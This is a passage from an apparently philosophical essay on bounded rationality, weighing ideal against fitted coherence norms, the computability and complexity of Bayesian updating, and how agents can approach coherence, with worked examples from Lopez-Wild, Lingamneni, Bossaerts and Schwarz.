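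Even a good estimator would depend on someone finding the right arguments. Christiano and colleagues' "no-coincidence principle" holds that every mathematical expression has some heuristic argument that adequately explains its value. If the principle is false, some long formulas have far more satisfying assignments than we would estimate by assuming independence, and no argument would correct the estimate.

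## What coherence can be asked of a bounded agent

Suppose someone offers you £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, so the laws of probability require you to be certain of it. Wolfgang Schwarz uses this example in *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, to show how far ordinary people are from coherence. Few would blame someone for failing, but philosophers disagree about whether that person fails to meet a standard that applies to them.

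### Ideal norms and fitted norms

Jennifer Carr defends ideal standards in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), and David Thorstad answers her in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024). Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* sets out both arguments and proposes a position between them.

Carr accepts that no human being is coherent, but she objects to replacing coherence, which is the same standard for everyone, with a lower standard for limited agents. Anyone who lowers the standard has to decide which limitations count. Theorists usually make allowances for a small memory or slow thinking, but not for implicit bias, delusional reasoning or a habit of reading causes into chance patterns. All of these are limitations of real minds, and Carr argues that only convention separates the ones we excuse from the ones we don't.

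On Thorstad's view, the standard is lowered only by limits of cognitive architecture, meaning the facts about an agent's capacities that stay fixed over time. These include the size of a person's working memory, but not the beliefs it holds on a particular morning. The resulting standard respects the principle that "ought" implies "can". It needn't be set by convention, since it can rest on expected utility, accuracy or any other usual foundation.

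This may not fully answer Carr. Some biases may be as permanent as the size of working memory, and they would then seem excusable under Thorstad's criterion. Thorstad also accepts that what is rational for an agent depends on its abilities and on the time and effort it takes to use them, so there is no general answer to whether an agent's beliefs should be coherent.

Deciding whether a calculation is worth doing can itself be difficult. *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality* (Lingamneni 2013) discusses Ian Hacking's rule that an agent should do a calculation only if knowing the result is worth at least the resources the calculation uses. With an NP-hard problem, the agent often can't tell how long the calculation will take, so it can't apply the rule. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski 2019) points out that many models in which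 the brain allocates its effort optimally involve optimisation problems that are themselves very hard. Thorstad could reply that an agent can meet a standard without consulting it, but defenders of ideal norms can give the same reply.

Lopez-Wild objects, against Carr, that everyone fails the ideal standard equally. A careful planner and someone who plans by tea leaves are both incoherent, and neither can learn from the standard how to improve. Carr's best reply would be that we can still rank people by how far they fall short of the ideal, which requires a measure of incoherence.

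### Norms for anything that computes

Lopez-Wild proposes testing a norm by whether any program could satisfy it, given unlimited time and memory. If none could, no real agent has to satisfy it. The test is the same for a person, a dog and a supercomputer, so it avoids Carr's objection. It also preserves a weak version of "ought" implies "can".

Lopez-Wild's test is very weak because it considers only whether a norm is computable, not how long the computation takes. Quickscore would need millions of years to diagnose the largest of the hospital cases, but the diagnosis is still computable. The test can therefore release agents from a norm, but passing it doesn't show that we can reasonably hold anyone to that norm. Lopez-Wild accepts that running time matters in applications, but defends the focus on computability as more general and better understood.

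Ackerman and colleagues constructed a computable prior that no program can condition on an exact measurement, and Lopez-Wild takes this result as a reason to look for other ways of updating. But independent noise in the measurement can make conditioning computable again, so one could just as well conclude from the result that an agent should avoid certain priors.

Lopez-Wild's main theorem is about infinite disjunctions. Everyone in this debate accepts finite additivity, the rule that the probabilities of two incompatible events add up to the probability of their disjunction. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite sequence of incompatible events. De Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 of winning but some number is certain to win.

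According to the theorem, a computable probability measure must be countably additive if its events are generated from a countable list of basic ones. Suppose a program receives each event as an endless list of answers, "yes" for each number in the event and "no" for each number outside it. The event that some number wins is then "yes" forever. A program for the fair lottery must at some point print an estimate close to 1 for this event, perhaps after reading a thousand answers. But it prints the same estimate for a list of a thousand yeses followed by endless noes, which describes an event with probability 0. This error can't happen if number n has probability 2^−(n+1), because the first thousand numbers then have nearly all the probability.

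Lopez-Wild concludes that a coherent, computable agent's probabilities must be countably additive, which holds when events are described by infinite lists but not for every way of describing them. Suppose a lottery draws one natural number, and each event is described by a finite list, as either "one of these numbers wins" or "some number other than these wins". A program can give every event of the first kind probability 0 and every event of the second kind probability 1. These probabilities are coherent and trivial to compute, but they are finitely and not countably additive.

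Lopez-Wild states the theorem for collections like this too, but the proof fails there. It requires the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on to come arbitrarily close to the set of all numbers. They don't in the topology that the proof uses, because the set of all numbers has a neighbourhood in which every set contains all the numbers from 1 upwards, and no finite set does. Demski's button agent is another counterexample. It gives probability 0.8 to an eventual press, but its probabilities for particular days sum to only 0.6, and it can compute all of these numbers. An agent that thinks in sentences can therefore be coherent and computable without being countably additive.

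### From rankings to numbers

Bolker's theorem shows that suitable preferences match some probabilities and desirabilities, but it doesn't show how to calculate them. Lopez-Wild has studied the same gap in two simpler theorems.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem covers gambles with known chances. Suppose an agent prefers outcome S to outcome R, and we assign utility 1 to S and 0 to R. If the agent prefers a third outcome, Q, to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of S and a 0.4 chance of R, but prefers the gamble to Q when the chance of S is 0.7, then the utility of Q is between 0.6 and 0.7. The classical proof shows that at some exact chance of S the agent is indifferent between Q and the gamble, but it gives no method for finding that chance.

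In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2024), Lopez-Wild gives a method that assumes preferences are continuous and that a program can list, for each simple gamble, everything the agent strictly prefers to it and everything it is strictly preferred to. The program can then narrow the interval around Q to any desired width, so the utility function is computable. It never has to confirm exact indifference, which no list of strict preferences could do. Conversely, a computable utility function yields such preferences if the set of outcomes is computably compact, as the numbers from 0 to 1 are. Whether this holds without compactness is an open question.

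Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, does the same for judgements that one event is more likely than another. The method divides all the possibilities into equally likely pieces and counts how many together are about as likely as the event. An event more likely than three of eight pieces but less likely than four has a probability between 0.375 and 0.5, and finer pieces narrow the range. The theorem shows that the agent's comparisons determine a single, computable probability measure. It requires that every event with positive probability split into smaller ones.

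Like Bolker's theorem, both begin with a complete, coherent ranking, and they set no limit on running time.

Lopez-Wild suggests a computable version of Savage's theorem as the next step. A computable version of Bolker's would face another obstacle, because preferences over events may not determine the probabilities. In the earlier worked example, replacing P by P + cV changes the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.2 + 2c without changing any preference. If every desirability is above −10, c can be Ω/10, where Ω is Chaitin's constant. The probability of A is then 0.2 + 0.2Ω, which is uncomputable. So a program might find some computable probabilities that fit the agent's preferences, but no one could tell from the preferences alone whether the agent's own probabilities were computable.

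### More events than sentences

Bolker's axioms also require more events than any language can describe. His events form a complete, atomless algebra, so infinite disjunctions of events are also events, and every possible event splits into finer ones.

In an endless series of coin tosses, let Eₙ be the event that the first head comes on toss n. Each Eₙ is possible, and no two can happen together. By completeness, the disjunction of the Eₙ for any set of whole numbers n is also an event, and different sets give different events. Georg Cantor proved that there are uncountably many sets of whole numbers, so there are uncountably many events.

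Sentences, by contrast, are finite strings of symbols, so we can put them all in one list. Any such list leaves out the disjunction of those Eₙ that do not imply the nth sentence, because this disjunction differs from the nth sentence over Eₙ for every n.

An agent whose events are sentences therefore can't literally satisfy Bolker's axioms, however much time it has, but it can still obey the averaging rule for every pair of incompatible sentences. If its probabilities are countably additive and its desirabilities are bounded, P and V extend to the missing disjunctions by standard measure theory, so a theorist can treat the agent's values as part of a complete ranking. Similarly, in Lopez-Wild's theorem about comparisons of likelihood, the full collection of events may be uncountable, but the program works with a countable collection of simple events that generates the rest.

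### Choosing as if one had calculated

An agent may be unable to rank even a finite set of options in time. Bossaerts and colleagues raise this objection to Savage's theory, which requires a complete ranking of acts. Ten goods make 1,024 possible bundles, and a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 products.

If the values of ten items add up, those ten values are enough to rank all 1,024 bundles, so the number of bundles alone doesn't make them hard to rank. The stronger part of the charge is about picking the best bundle that an agent can afford or carry, which is the knapsack problem and is NP-hard. In an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265, the best choice is three items that weigh 97, 52 and 116. There are 82 ways to fill the knapsack. If each is equally likely to come up, an agent that tries them at random needs about 245 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding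 the best one, whereas listing them all takes 82 steps. Repeated sampling and Bayesian updating can be a poor way to reduce uncertainty that comes from not having done a calculation.

Economists often answer that Savage's theory is only a claim that people choose as if they maximised expected utility, not a description of their calculations. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that if people's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, then people have somehow solved it. This is a good reply to a claim about how people behave, but a weaker one to philosophers such as James Joyce, who treat expected utility as an account of what makes a choice right, not as a procedure for making it.

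Schwarz agrees that maximising expected utility doesn't require calculating it. If calculation takes time or effort, acting at once often has higher expected utility than calculating first. An agent's values can also make choices easier. Someone who values carrying out plans can decide once to go to the shop and then keep walking. Habits and obedience to orders save effort in the same way.

But such an agent is maximising a utility function that includes loyalty to the plan. Schwarz accepts that carrying on with the plan can then maximise utility even if the original decision was a mistake. An agent that cared only about the final outcome would still face the harder problem.

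The economist Modibo Camara has shown that, roughly, an agent that always maximises expected utility and can always choose in polynomial time must have values that let it treat its decisions separately, unless P = NP. Suppose it faces 100 yes-or-no decisions. If its utility is a sum with one term for each decision, it can settle them one at a time. But if each term depends on two decisions, finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, because the problem includes maximum satisfiability for two-variable clauses as a special case.

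An agent that treats decisions separately can miss a sure gain. In an example Lingamneni takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, one ticket costs 10 and pays 25 if X happens, and another costs 10 and pays 25 if X doesn't happen. Anyone who buys both gains 5. But a cautious agent that puts the probability of X somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each ticket by its lowest expected value, refuses both because each is worth 0.3 × 25 − 10 = −2.5. It would buy both if it considered them together, but Lingamneni proves that finding such sure gains in a long list of bets is NP-hard, even if each bet depends on only three facts.

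An agent with a precise probability for X buys at least one of the tickets without comparing them. The difficulty remains, because the agent then has to find precise probabilities that are jointly coherent.

Lingamneni concludes that rationality requires an agent to notice a sure gain when the list of possible cases is short, perhaps up to 16 for a human, and that the requirement has no sharp cutoff. That seems right about the ticket example. It also partly supports Carr's position, since a number like 16 comes from judgement and not from the theory.

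### Getting closer to coherence

An agent that can't be fully coherent may still benefit from being less incoherent. Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that if an agent moves towards coherence in the right way, it becomes less vulnerable to Dutch books and more accurate whatever happens.

One can also measure incoherence by how far an agent's probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones. The earlier agent gave A and B probability 0.6 each and "A and B" probability 0.1, so a bookmaker could guarantee that it lost at least 0.1. If we measure distance by adding the squares of the changes, the nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.567, 0.567 and 0.133. If the agent moves halfway to these values, the same bets guarantee a loss of 0.05.

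We can score the agent's accuracy by summing MacFie's squared penalty over the three statements. The last column shows a different repair, which lowers the probability of A to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

| What happens | Original error | Nearest coherent probabilities | Only A lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.130 | 1.127 | 1.220 |
| Only A | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.620 |
| Only B | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.420 |
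| Neither | 0.730 | 0.660 | 0.620 |

Both repairs make the agent coherent, but only moving to the nearest coherent probabilities reduces the error in every case. Each step along the straight line towards them also reduces the error. The benefits of approximate coherence therefore depend on how the agent changes its probabilities as well as on how incoherent it remains.

This gives Carr part of the reply she needs, because we can use an ideal to rank agents who don't reach it. But the ranking won't always put the careful planner above the reader of tea leaves, since someone who trusts tea leaves completely and consistently can be perfectly coherent.

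Finding the right route to coherence can be intractable. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to "F is true and a coin lands heads", where F is a long logical formula, and states no other probabilities. If some setting of the variables satisfies F, then 1/2 is coherent. If none does, the only coherent probability is 0, and the agent's distance from coherence is 1/2. A fast method that always estimated this distance to within 0.24 would solve satisfiability. So would a fast method that changed the agent's probability exactly when some change was sure to make it more accurate.

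Lingamneni uses this kind of difficulty to argue against the philosopher Isaac Levi, who holds that agents must get as close to the ideal as they can, using training, therapy and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni calls the ideal "unapproachable" as well as unachievable. As with Quickscore, a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger problems.

A bounded agent can still move closer to coherence by repairing the small inconsistencies it finds. If it finds three inconsistent beliefs among thousands, it can move those three to their nearest coherent values and leave the others alone. This reduces its total squared error however the events turn out, because nothing else has changed. It also brings the agent closer to every fully coherent set of probabilities, since any such set must be coherent about those three events. But the agent may run out of small inconsistencies to repair while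 a large one remains, as with the map of 102 regions whose flaw disappears if any single region is left out. P-coherence and logical induction also allow some inconsistencies that are hard to find.

An agent can easily be fully coherent if it will accept any coherent set of probabilities. It can pick one possible case and give each statement probability 1 if it is true in that case and 0 if it isn't. Or it can draw a thousand cases at random, keep them, and set each statement's probability to the fraction of those cases in which it is true. Either way, the probabilities are exactly coherent and quick to compute. The desirabilities are too, if the agent calculates each event's desirability by averaging a quickly computed utility over the cases in which the event is true.

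The drawback is that a possible event that happens in none of the thousand cases has probability 0 and no desirability. If the agent then learns that the event has happened, it has no cases left to reason from. The hard part is being coherent while also respecting one's evidence or initial opinions.

Approximating the ideal may not be the best use of limited resources. Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* cites work showing that many common problems of statistical inference are intractable even if we ask only for approximate answers. Davis adds that simple non-Bayesian rules sometimes do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

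### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Nearly all the hardness results concern the worst case, so a fast method could still succeed on every problem an agent will meet.

Lingamneni has two replies to this objection. First, coherence is supposed to protect an agent from people who want to exploit it, and they can look for problems where the agent's shortcuts fail. Attackers already do this to websites by sending inputs that make a program run for as long as possible. Second, anyone who says a principle works in ordinary cases should explain which cases are ordinary.

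The reply about exploitation is convincing when an opponent can construct hard problems, as the bookmaker does by multiplying two primes. It matters less for a doctor, because no opponent is designing her cases to be hard. Researchers have partly met the demand for an account of the easy cases. Low treewidth identifies some of them, and Bossaerts and colleagues report that the hardest cases of several NP-complete problems lie within a narrow range of measurable properties. They also say that little is known about where everyday problems fall, and that many of the real-world cases researchers have studied are hard.

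Bossaerts and Murawski tested people on knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items and a five-minute limit. About 77 per cent of participants solved the problems that were easiest by a standard measure, and about 7 per cent solved the hardest. People spent more effort on the harder problems but still did worse on them.

These results show that complexity affects human choices even in quite small problems. A set of 12 items has only 4,096 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly, so the results don't show that the problems are intractable in the technical sense. They fit Thorstad's view that the standard should depend on the agent's own capacities better than they fit any standard based on how running time grows.

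An agent can also reduce the work by making assumptions about its world and its values. Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about 50 independent propositions. There are 2^50 possible worlds, so storing a probability and a utility for each takes about 2.25 quadrillion numbers. If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, its utilities take 2^20 numbers, or about a million. If the values of those 20 also add up, its utilities take only 40 numbers.

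The number of probabilities the robot needs can be reduced in the same way. With 100 possible states at each moment, there are 100^10 possible histories of ten moments. If each state depends only on the one before, the robot needs 99 probabilities for the first state and 9,900 for each of the nine transitions, or 89,199 in all.

Schwarz says that such assumptions generally aren't enough to make updating and choice tractable. Designers of artificial agents also ignore the distant future, use approximate methods, and let the system calculate more carefully when more is at stake. The assumptions can also be false: a robot may have perfectly coherent beliefs and still expect the wrong things if it treats open windows and crowded streets as independent when warm weather causes both.
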